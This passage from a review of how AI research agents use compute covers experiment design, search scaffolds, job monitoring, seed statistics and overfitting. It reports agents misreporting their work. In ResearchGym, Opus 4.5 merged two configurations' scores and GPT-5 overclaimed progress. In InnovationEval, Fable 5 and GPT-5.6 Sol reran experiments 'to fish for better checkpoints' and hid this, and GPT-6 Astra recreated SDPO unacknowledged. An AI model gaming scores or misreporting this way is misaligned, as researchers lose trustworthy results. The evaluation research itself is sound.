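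The plateau that o1 reached after an hour is a poor guide to what newer agents can do when they have a clear score to improve. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* followed agents for days as they tried to improve the optimizer used to train a small language model. Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap to the human record after 24 hours and 82% after 8.7 days. Claude Opus 4.8 went from about 16% to 39% in three days. Prime Intellect shows only each model's best result, out of 153 runs by 18 models, so a typical run probably did worse.

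There is much less reason to expect the same on open-ended questions. The agents Kirgis and colleagues studied had six days and still produced papers that the graders rejected. Several shorter runs might have explored more approaches, but without a score, someone would still have had to read the papers and decide which, if any, was right.

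## Choosing, sizing and watching experiments

Within a run, an agent picks an idea, tests it with little compute, scales it up, watches the job and records the result, and it may repeat this cycle dozens of times. Each step can waste compute in a different way, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any part of the research process can hold back the whole loop.

### What each step can waste

An agent learns little from testing an idea very close to one it has already tried, even if the job runs perfectly, unless it is repeating the experiment to measure noise.

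A quick test before a full run protects against bugs. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to train a classifier for toxic online comments. Its first script crashed after 31 seconds because it used a setting that the model did not support. The agent removed the setting, and the corrected script ran for two hours. The mistake wasted little time because it stopped the script near the start, but a mistake in the code that saves the predictions would have come to light only after two hours of training. A good test therefore runs every stage, including evaluation and saving, on a tiny amount of data.

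Suppose a three-hour job has a 30% chance of containing a bug that ruins it, and a five-minute test would catch four out of five such bugs. The test then saves 0.3 × 0.8 × 180 ≈ 43 minutes on average. The agent can also use the test to decide how large the full job should be. If 100 training steps take 40 seconds, 30,000 steps will take about 3 hours and 20 minutes, so an agent with two hours left should shrink the job before launching it. Timing a few steps would have shown that Opus 4.5's job on PostTrainBench needed fifteen hours. Successive halving sets the size of each test in advance, but an agent that designs its own experiments has to choose the size each time.

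An agent can lose hours waiting for a job that has crashed, or throw away good work by cancelling a job that is only slow. It may also have to rerun an experiment if it doesn't record the result, or if it changes the evaluation so that it can't compare the result with earlier ones.

### ResearchGym's five tasks

ResearchGym shows most of these mistakes in one set of runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 conference papers from 2025, used a language model to narrow them to 90, and chose five by hand. They kept each paper's data, grading scripts and baselines (earlier methods), but removed the paper's own method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. It could run the grader at any time and search the web, except for pages about the source papers.

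The tasks were to teach an image classifier new categories without making it forget old ones, to split materials-science text into tokens, to match images with text, to explain which parts of a time series led to a model's prediction, and to improve the store of past experience that a reinforcement learning system learns from. Together they had 39 sub-tasks. GPT-5 ran each task three times in a simple scaffold, with one A100 GPU, $10 of tokens and 12 hours per run. The table gives one measure from each task's main sub-task. Runs without a valid result count as zero.

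| Task | Average of 3 runs | Best of 3 | Strongest baseline | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image categories (accuracy) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Materials-science text (F1 score) | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Matching images to text (recall) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining time series (CPD) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reinforcement learning (return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

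The agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The baselines' code was already in the agent's folder, so in most runs it would have scored higher by submitting a baseline unchanged.

The successful run, on the time series task, beat the paper's own method on the measure in the table. On the task's second measure it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573, but Garikaparthi and colleagues put its overall lead over the baseline at 11.5%. In this run the agent tracked its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work. Runs on this task took more than four hours on average to reach a first attempt at the main sub-task. On the reinforcement learning task the agent made its first attempt after 14 minutes and averaged 14% of the paper's result. A quick first attempt therefore didn't guarantee a good result, though two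 tasks are too few to show that slower starts are better.

Scores mostly stopped rising after about nine hours, and the agent spent later hours on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones it had already run. When Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another $10 and 12 hours, the results did not improve. The same happened when Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra day.

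Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent mainly lacked good ideas. They gave it the core idea of each paper's method, without code or settings, and ran each task once more. These runs averaged 53% of the papers' scores, compared with 39% for the ordinary runs, but still did not beat the baselines. They concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them. That conclusion is tentative because each task had only one such run. The hint also greatly improved the result on the materials-science task, from 49% of the paper's score in the best ordinary run to 83%.

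The reinforcement learning task supports their view more clearly. The hint described a model that generates artificial experience to learn from. The agent's plan showed that it understood this, but its generator never produced any data. The log recorded zero artificial examples at every checkpoint, which was reason enough to stop and fix the generator, but the agent went on training. It predicted that returns "should improve substantially" and later described its pipeline as in a strong state, each time after changing code or launching a job rather than after seeing a good result. The final return was 71, about a fiftieth of the baseline's.

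Newer models in commercial scaffolds had similar problems, even with a budget of $20 and 24 hours. GPT-5.2 Codex in Codex averaged 62% of the papers' scores, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code averaged 24%. Some of Opus's failures came from how it recorded results. On the image-matching task, it tested two configurations, one that scored 79% from image to text and almost nothing in the other direction, and one that did the reverse. It then reported both high scores as if a single method had achieved them, so Garikaparthi and colleagues discarded the result.

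### The same idea under different names

The agents' methods had different names but were often nearly the same. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the image-category task. The resulting methods, with names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, all added a small set of trainable weights to the model and penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier categories. Every method for matching images with text pushed the model towards more confident matches, and four of five methods for time series were variants of one existing technique.

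The instructions left the approach open and strongly encouraged the agents to look for inspiration in the literature, but the agents rarely did. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the agents often took their approach from the baseline code they could see. For the materials-science task, the original researchers had collected thousands of documents, built a new dataset and fine-tuned a model on it. The agents always wrote text-matching rules instead. Such rules are much quicker to try, so a preference for quick experiments can keep an agent from trying an idea that needs a lot of work before it shows any result.

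### Letting the scaffold choose

The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym chose what to try next. In many other systems, the scaffold makes that choice. It stores every solution so far with its score, selects one, and prompts the language model to edit it. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a search policy, which selects the solution to work on, combined with operators, the kinds of edit the model can make. The operators in its system, AIRA, include "draft", which writes a new solution, "debug", which repairs a broken one, and "improve", which tries to raise the score of a working one.

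**Greedy search** is the simplest of the policies they compared.

1. Draft a few solutions, typically five, and score them.
2. Select the one with the highest score and ask the model to improve it.
3. Score the new version and return to step 2.

AIDE, the scaffold that o1-preview used on RE-Bench, works roughly as a greedy search, but sometimes picks a crashed solution at random and tries to repair it. Greedy search puts its compute into the solution that currently looks best. If the best early draft has little room for improvement, the search can use the whole budget on it while a weaker draft with more potential gets no further attempts.

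**Monte Carlo tree search** arranges solutions in a tree, with each edited version below the solution it came from. Starting at the top, the scaffold moves at each fork to the branch with the highest value of

average score + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the branch, N is the number of times it has passed through the fork, and c sets how much it favours branches it has rarely tried. When it reaches the end of a branch, it asks the model for several new edits, scores them and updates the averages above them.

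Suppose the scaffold has tried branch A nine times, with an average score of 0.7, and branch B once, with a score of 0.5. With c = 0.5, A's value is 0.95 and B's is 1.26, so the scaffold tries B, whereas a greedy search would stay with A. If two more attempts at B also average 0.5, B's value falls to just below A's and the scaffold returns to A.

**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of solutions. It selects parents, usually favouring high scorers, and asks the model to edit one parent or combine two. The new solutions replace weak members of the population. The search can develop several approaches side by side and combine a good data-processing step from one with a good model from another, but it has to divide the budget among them.

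Toledo and colleagues tested different combinations of search policy and operators on past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The best combination earned a medal in 47.7% of attempts, compared with 39.6% for the previous best system. They found that strong results depended on how well the policy and operators suited each other. A search policy can only choose among the solutions that the operators produce, so if nearly every edit breaks the code or changes only a minor setting, even a very good policy has few good solutions to choose from.

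Success on Kaggle contests may not carry over to other research. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried two tree-search systems on ResearchGym. Both performed poorly, although one of them, ML-Master, held the record on the full set of Kaggle contests. This is possibly because a Kaggle solution usually fits in a single script, while the ResearchGym tasks require changes across an unfamiliar codebase and many separate evaluations.

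Some scaffolds make even less use of results. According to *FML-bench*, the first version of The AI Scientist, an early system for automating research, generated a batch of ideas and tried them one by one, with no feedback between them. It would try the second idea even if the first had failed for a reason that applied to both. Its successor uses tree search and a journal that carries lessons from one branch to another.

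*AIRA_2* (2026) reports results for a successor to AIRA on 30 Kaggle contests. The system's average percentile rank was 81.5% after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest rival. After 72 hours it was 83.1%, so tripling the time added 1.6 points. The system also beat the best published result on 6 of 20 research tasks outside Kaggle.

### Does variety improve results?

Making agents try more varied ideas might help if they keep returning to the same one. Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested this with 11,000 runs on 75 Kaggle contests, using six models in AIDE and AIRA scaffolds. The runs took 264,000 GPU-hours, an average of 24 per run.

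They looked at the first few solutions that each agent drafted, five at most, and noted the type of machine-learning model that each would train. They then measured variety by the entropy of these choices,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that used type i. An agent that always chose the same type would have an entropy of 0. One that divided its drafts evenly among 8 types would have an entropy of 3, and among 16 types, 4. Most of the agents fell between about 2.5 and 4.5, and those with higher entropy tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

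Stronger models may simply have more ideas, which could also explain the similar correlation in *FML-bench*. The results formed two clusters, a more successful one containing OpenAI's o3 and two gpt-oss models, and a less successful one containing three other models.

The scaffold also affects how varied the first drafts are. With o3, 70% of AIDE's first drafts used either gradient-boosted decision trees or convolutional neural networks. In AIRA's greedy scaffold, the two most common model types made up only 39%. Both scaffolds search greedily, so the difference comes from their operators, prompts and memory. AIRA shows the model its earlier drafts and asks for something different each time, starting with a simple solution, then two of moderate complexity, then two advanced ones.

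To test whether variety in ideas itself helps, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed AIRA's prompts to ask for similar ideas and removed any mention of diversity or complexity. They ran DeepSeek R1 with both versions of the prompts on 22 contests, ten times each, using greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search. The agents performed worse when their ideas were less varied.

This is better evidence than the correlation because the model stayed the same. However, the new prompts also removed the request for advanced solutions, so some of the decline may have come from simpler ideas rather than more similar ones. The entropy measure also covers only the type of model each solution uses, so it would count two solutions that use convolutional networks as identical even if they prepare the data very differently.

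### Putting a price on each step

The search policies above count attempts, although one attempt may cost many times as much as another. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery*, which proved how much an agent can lose by ignoring cost, also presents CostAda, a method that accounts for it. Zhang and colleagues designed CostAda for systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. The system develops several groups of programs, and CostAda decides which group to work on.

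After each step, CostAda records two gains. The local gain is the improvement over the best program in the same group, and the global gain is the improvement over the best program found anywhere. It then gives the group a credit of

(λ × global gain + (1 − λ) × local gain) / (1 + λ × log(1 + cost))

where λ is the share of the budget already spent and cost is the step's price relative to a typical step. (A minimum value for λ in the denominator makes cost count from the start.) Early on, a group earns credit for improving on its own record, even if it is behind the others, because there is still time for it to catch up. Near the end, only a new overall record earns much.

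This credit controls how widely CostAda explores within a group. CostAda makes small refinements to the best programs in a group with high recent credit, and uses more unusual starting points in a group with low credit. To choose the next group, it counts only global gains, adjusted for cost, and adds a bonus for groups it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the money runs out. When progress stalls, CostAda can spend money on asking the model for a list of new tactics, but only if enough would remain to test them.

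CostAda penalizes budget use only mildly. Suppose two steps bring the same gain when a tenth of the budget remains, but one uses six times as much of it as the other. With natural logarithms, the step that uses more still gets 59% of the other's credit. Dividing the gain by the full amount used, as in the strategy from Zhang and colleagues' proof, would give it 17%. The logarithm keeps a single call with unusually high use from ruling out a promising group, but it also makes CostAda tolerate a good deal of inefficiency.

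Zhang and colleagues tested CostAda on eight program-discovery benchmarks with two models, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4. CostAda had the best final result in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model, and in 13 of them it matched the final result of the strongest competing method with half the budget or less. The budget covered only the language model's tokens and did not count the compute used to run and score the programs. In machine-learning research, the score usually comes from a training job that costs more than the tokens, so CostAda would need to include GPU time in its prices before similar savings could be expected.

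*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, the Budget-Aware Value Tree, for agents that answer questions by searching for information. After each step, the language model judges how much the step added and raises or lowers the branch's value V. Asking about progress instead of overall quality is meant to limit the model's tendency to overrate its own work. The agent tries a different direction if the step added nothing, continues along the branch if it helped, and answers once V passes a threshold.

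The method chooses the next branch at random, with probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. With the full budget left, the agent picks the better branch 67% of the time. With half left it does so 80% of the time, and with a quarter left, 94%. The agent therefore explores early and concentrates on its best branch later. It has separate limits on tokens and tool calls, and r follows whichever is closer to running out. A rule like this might have warned GPT-5.6 Sol that it was running out of money while it still had plenty of time.

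Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that require several linked facts. With a small budget, it did better than independent parallel attempts with four times the budget. None of the tests involved machine-learning research, where a step's results can take hours to arrive and are harder to judge. A model can usually detect whether a web page contains the fact it needs, but its judgement of whether a training job has made progress after 10% of its run is much less certain. A wrong value would steer more and more of the budget to the wrong branch as r falls.

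### Watching the job

Agents can also waste compute after choosing a good experiment, by failing to notice what happens to it. The longest example in ResearchGym comes from Claude Code on the image-category task. The agent started a training job whose log file stopped changing at 12:57. It checked the file at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13, found the same timestamp and file size each time, and remarked that the timestamp was stuck. But because memory use had risen, it decided that the job was probably still running and had not yet written its output to the log. The job had crashed, and the agent had lost at least eight hours, a third of the 24 that Garikaparthi and colleagues normally allowed Claude Code.

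Other agents made the opposite mistake. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent a tool for launching several jobs at once and checking on them, which should have let it test more ideas in the same time. On the reinforcement learning task, it launched three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Its final return was zero. On the image-matching task, it produced only the results of a quick trial. Across the five tasks, the agent completed 11% of sub-tasks with the tool and 26.5% without it. Each task had only one run with the tool, but judging by the logs, the drop was probably not just bad luck, since the agent spent much of its time dealing with problems with the parallel jobs.

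In both cases the agent relied on signs that did not show whether the job was making progress. A crashed or stuck job can still occupy memory and keep a GPU busy, and a healthy job can run for a while before writing any output. Garikaparthi and colleagues recommend comparing successive versions of the log. To make this easier, an agent can have its script write the current step number to a file every minute. If the number has not changed after ten minutes, the job has probably stalled. Simple instructions in the prompt did not fix the agents' monitoring, and Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest training models to monitor jobs better.

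More recent internal figures from OpenAI look much better. In November 2026, the company published estimates of how often agents complete tasks from its researchers without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate between 1 August and 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. For all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

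The models are newer than those in ResearchGym, which probably explains part of the difference, but the work also differs. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the difficult ones for themselves, and OpenAI cautions that changes in what they delegate may have affected the trend. An agent watching a colleague's training run has that as its main job and can probably alert someone when it is unsure. The ResearchGym agents had nobody to ask, and they were watching jobs built on code they had just written while trying to plan the rest of the project.

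An unattended agent with a 79% success rate would also make frequent mistakes. If it monitors five jobs in a run and has an independent 79% chance of handling each one correctly, it handles all five correctly only 31% of the time. The harm from a mistake depends on how soon the agent discovers it.

Good monitoring also doesn't improve the choice of experiments. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. But the researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, though they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

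## When another experiment would tell the agent nothing new

An experiment is uninformative if no likely result would change the agent's next decision. This can happen in three ways.

Sometimes the answer is already clear. If one recipe has scored 48% and 50% on two seeds and another has scored 31% and 33%, a third seed of each won't reverse the order.

A test can also be too noisy to give an answer. Suppose an agent thinks a new recipe is either 0.2 points worse than its current one or 0.2 points better, and that worse is twice as likely. It plans to train each recipe once, but scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It should switch only if the new recipe scores at least 0.55 points higher, which will happen about 15% of the time, so the two runs will probably not change its decision.

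Finally, the agent may take the same action whatever the experiment shows. An agent doesn't need to measure whether a new data mixture adds two points or five if it will use the mixture in its last job either way. An agent with 40 minutes left gains nothing from learning that a recipe works if the recipe takes two hours to train.

More data may also do little for an agent with the wrong hypothesis. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, agents buy experiments in simulated worlds and submit a program that has to pass hidden tests. For worlds that a GPT agent had solved, the researchers fitted the structure of its solution to the experiments that unsuccessful agents had bought. The fitted program passed in 193 of 210 cases, or 136 when the fitting started only from random values. Fitting the unsuccessful agents' structures to the GPT agent's experiments worked in only 11 of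 197 cases. Most of the unsuccessful agents already had enough data to support the right answer, so they needed a new hypothesis, or an experiment that could show the old one was wrong.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Researchers often plan a comparison for 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that if two recipes are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The second means that if one recipe really is better by the assumed amount, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The number of seeds each recipe needs is

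n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the seed noise (the standard deviation between seeds) and δ is the true gain. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With seed noise of 0.4 points and a true gain of 0.2, n is about 63. If each job takes two hours, the 126 jobs take 252 hours, so an agent with ten hours can't settle the question this way. A gain of a full point would need only three seeds per recipe.

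Sharing seeds can reduce the number greatly. If both recipes use the same seed, they can see their training examples in the same order and often start from the same weights. A lucky seed then tends to raise both scores, and the luck cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is

n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

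With a correlation of 0.9, this comes to about 7 pairs, or 14 jobs instead of 126. An agent that has to estimate the noise from the same few pairs needs about nine pairs. In the earlier example with two-to-one odds, a single pair on a shared seed would change the agent's decision 31% of the time, close to the 33% for a perfect test. But the agent has to check that the correlation exists, because a new model size or dataset can alter training so much that a shared seed no longer helps.

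An agent doesn't always need this much certainty. If two recipes take the same compute and time, and the agent has no other reason to prefer one, it should use the one that scored higher, even after one seed each. With a true gain of 0.2 points, this picks the better recipe 64% of the time with separate seeds and 87% with a shared one. Stronger evidence matters when the agent will report the gain as a finding or build many later experiments on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that automated pipelines now routinely run significance tests but have no comparable method for deciding whether a test has enough power.

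Total scores can stay stable even when results on individual tasks vary a lot. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three identical runs of one system passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, yet 20 of the tasks switched between pass and fail. The researchers calculated from these switches that a single run on 33 tasks could reliably detect only gains of at least about 25 percentage points. Running every task three times lowered that minimum to 14 points.

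### Stopping a comparison early

Fixing the number of seeds in advance can waste compute, because a large gain may be obvious after a few pairs of runs. But an agent that tests for significance after every pair and stops at the first good result will find too many false gains. The running average fluctuates with noise, and each check is another chance to stop when it happens to be high. At the 5% level, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false gain to about 14%, and ten raise it to 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, the agent would eventually get a significant result even for a recipe that is no better than the baseline.

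The solution is sequential testing, in which the agent follows a rule, fixed in advance, that accounts for repeated checks. Statisticians have worked on such rules since the 1940s. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies one to agents that improve themselves by rewriting their instructions.

1. The agent tries a problem with the old and the new instructions, and ignores it if both succeed or both fail.
2. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time only the new instructions succeed, and by 0.5 each time only the old ones do.
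3. It adopts the new instructions as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the evaluation budget runs out first, it keeps the old ones.

If the new instructions are no better than the old ones, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the agent checks. Eight wins in a row are enough for the agent to adopt a change.

ZayxShawn compared PACE with the usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score. The agents were small models solving school mathematics problems, with 40 problems for choosing changes and 120 fresh ones for checking them. When one available change was a real improvement, agents using the usual rule adopted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes did not help on the fresh problems. With PACE, agents adopted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When no real improvement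 was available, agents using the usual rule still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points. With PACE, agents adopted almost none.

The 1-in-20 limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tests a hundred useless changes may still adopt about five. PACE can also miss real gains. When ZayxShawn reduced the real improvement to about 18 points, agents using PACE gained 14 points and agents using the usual rule gained all 18.

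PACE would also use a lot of compute to compare training recipes, because each pair requires two training jobs. It counts which recipe won each pair and ignores by how much. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the better recipe wins 87% of pairs, and the stake would take about a dozen pairs to reach 20, compared with seven pairs for the fixed test. A sequential rule that used the size of each gap would need fewer pairs than PACE.

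### The nanoGPT races

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes in detail how agents dealt with noise in the optimizer runs described earlier. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. It had to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

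To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect adopted these rules because models in earlier runs had abused the number of repeats to pass the test.

The instructions included an estimate of the seed noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate. In 42, it also discovered that the same recipe on the same seed gives a slightly different loss each time, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the instructions. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that discovered it could compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect gains that separate seeds would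 have hidden, without using more compute. Several models redesigned their screening to use this comparison.

The runs in which agents measured the noise tended to rank near the top. This may be partly because stronger models are better at both measuring noise and finding improvements.

Prime Intellect also compared the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. The ranking was almost the same at equal numbers of experiments as at equal time, so their lead did not come only from running more experiments. Opus 5 got down to 3,045 steps in 24 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol's best result after 6.1 days was 3,042.

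The rankings are noisy. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours, 43 apart after 100 experiments and 40 apart after 300,000 output tokens. Fable 5's lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 at 24 hours is therefore too small to rank one above the other, but GPT-5.5 was 189 steps behind Opus 5. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising run.

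### Rejecting a good idea on one weak test

Almost all the models in the nanoGPT races proposed the same winning ideas, but the weaker ones often discarded them. They dropped whole families of methods after testing only one seed, rejected ideas because their own runs crashed, and ignored gains too small to set a record alone. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, a useful method, because of bugs in its own code.

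A comparison of two recipes can easily rank them in the wrong order. If seed noise is 0.4 points and each recipe is run once on a separate seed, a recipe that is truly 0.2 points better scores lower 36% of the time. Running each recipe on three separate seeds reduces this to 27%, while running both once on the same seed reduces it to 13%. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made a related mistake by committing too quickly to unpromising approaches.

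The stronger nanoGPT agents tested borderline results on three seeds instead of one, and used all eight only when they judged from their noise estimates that it was worthwhile. They also retested old ideas after changing the recipe, which can make a repeated experiment informative. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned and set a record with it under the new recipe. Kimi K3 removed two components that had helped set its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

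A failed test may also reflect a bug rather than a bad idea, and running more seeds of the same code won't show which. When Kimi K3 first tried an optimizer called SOAP, the loss was 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for methods like the baseline. K3 built a tiny artificial problem that reproduced the failure, found that the optimizer's updates were pointing in almost useless directions, and fixed the code. The loss fell to 3.57, still above 3.31, and K3 rejected SOAP. The rule for claiming records implies that the loss varies by only about 0.001 between seeds, so K3 had no reason to run a second seed.

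Some scaffolds make decisions like these automatically. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents shares the best recipe found so far and replaces it at once if a new recipe scores more than two standard deviations higher. A smaller gain has to appear again with a second random seed. If it doesn't, the scaffold records the new recipe as a near-miss.

If the champion's recorded score is its true average, a useless change passes this test 26% of the time, compared with 50% under a rule that accepts any increase. But a real gain of half a standard deviation, like the 0.2 points in the example, passes only 50% of the time. The record of near-misses is therefore useful as a list of ideas that may deserve another test.

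*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems that measures how much scores vary between random seeds before it accepts any gain as real. It tests each new idea on one seed, then repeats the best one on several new seeds. The agent reports the average of the repeats and leaves out the original score, which was probably inflated by luck because the agent chose it for being the highest.

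### Repeating an experiment whose answer is known

Repeated runs help an agent estimate a recipe's average score, but they mislead it if it keeps only the best result. With seed noise of 0.4 points, the best of ten runs of an unchanged recipe will be about 0.6 points above the recipe's average, which is three times the real gain in the example.

The research group Epoch AI saw agents do this in InnovationEval, a test of whether they can discover a new machine-learning method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The task was to beat a strong baseline by inventing a method for improving an already trained language model. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had recently developed, in which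 a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

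When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye excluded the resulting gains, and say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion or incoherent behaviour.

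Both reports also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or relied on earlier work. Most of the text was not directly false, so a reader could discover the problem only by checking the experiments.

Keeping the best of several runs can be legitimate on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to submit a trained model, because one model may really be better than another trained with the same recipe. On InnovationEval the agent has to submit a method, so the best run's score can be misleading, since the next person to use the method won't get the same lucky seed.

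Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did not match its results either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly recreating SDPO, which it did not mention in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. The original researchers had already shown that the method works, so the negative results probably had more to do with Fable 5.1's implementation than with the idea.

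The TraceML study found that agents seldom rerun unchanged code, and many of the nanoGPT agents needed more repeats, so these cases don't show that agents repeat experiments too often in general. Users also can't rely on agents to report their repeats honestly. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), advanced agents refused to report results selectively in one setting, but reported them selectively in up to 100% of their analyses in another.

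### Gains that vanish on new data

An agent can be misled if it makes every choice using the same validation set, the examples on which it compares its models, even if it averages scores over many seeds. When it keeps the highest-scoring model, it selects partly for a lucky fit to those examples, and it does so again each time it builds on that model and compares the results. Running more seeds doesn't remove the problem, because every run is scored on the same examples.

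Suppose an agent tests 100 models on 500 problems, and each model has a true accuracy of 50%. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 55.6%, and the extra 5.6 points will disappear on new problems. Real variants of one recipe tend to get the same problems right, which makes this false gain smaller. With a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, it is about 1.8 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much research agents overfit when they repeatedly check their work against the same validation data. They gave agents based on Claude Opus eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, and allowed up to several hundred attempts on each. The agents saw their validation scores but not the validation examples. The researchers also scored the models on separate data that the agents never used. The two scores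 rose together on all eight tasks, with no sign of overfitting.

The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. This restriction also limits how misleading the validation score can be. With high probability,

|validation score − true score| ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation examples, N is the number of different sequences of answers the agent could have received, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements, and divided a 5% risk equally among the improvements. With 5,000 examples, the first model's score can be off by at most 2.4 points. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible sequences, but the limit only rises to 4.7 points, because N appears inside a logarithm.

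The results were very different when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy by any means. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Agents often got these gains by training on the validation examples.

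Bertran and colleagues then asked a fresh agent to reproduce each model from a description of at most 128 tokens, without the validation set. A description that short can usually hold a good method but not the quirks of particular examples. The fresh agents failed to reproduce any of the 38 overfitted models, but failed on only 6 of the other 64. Reproducing a result from a short description is a useful check for overfitting, though it requires another training run.

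An unreliable evaluation can look like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) first let agents in Kaggle contests choose their own validation data and report their own scores, as several earlier systems had done. The agents' average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days brought no improvement. The researchers then fixed the validation data in advance, hid the correct answers, computed the scores outside the agents' control, and kept separate data for choosing the final submission. With these changes, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

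Choosing the final submission with separate data made little difference, though it should have helped a good deal if the agents had been overfitting the data that guided their search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier stagnation came mainly from inconsistent evaluation, where a lucky data split or a bug could make a poor solution look good. They warn that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

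The size of the validation set helps explain why ZayxShawn found so many false gains and Bertran and colleagues found so few. A score of 50% on ZayxShawn's 40 problems has a standard error of about 8 points. The same score has a standard error of 0.7 points on 5,000 examples, the smallest validation set in Bertran and colleagues' main classification tests.

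## Abandoning a direction and returning to one

An agent whose approach has stopped improving can do four things. It can adjust the approach, for example by lowering the learning rate. It can pivot to a different approach while keeping its data and evaluation code. It can restart the project from the instructions, discarding its plan and code. Or it can return to an approach it set aside. The agent in the imagined ten-hour run adjusted its learning rate, pivoted to reinforcement learning, and returned to its 50% model when reinforcement learning fell behind.

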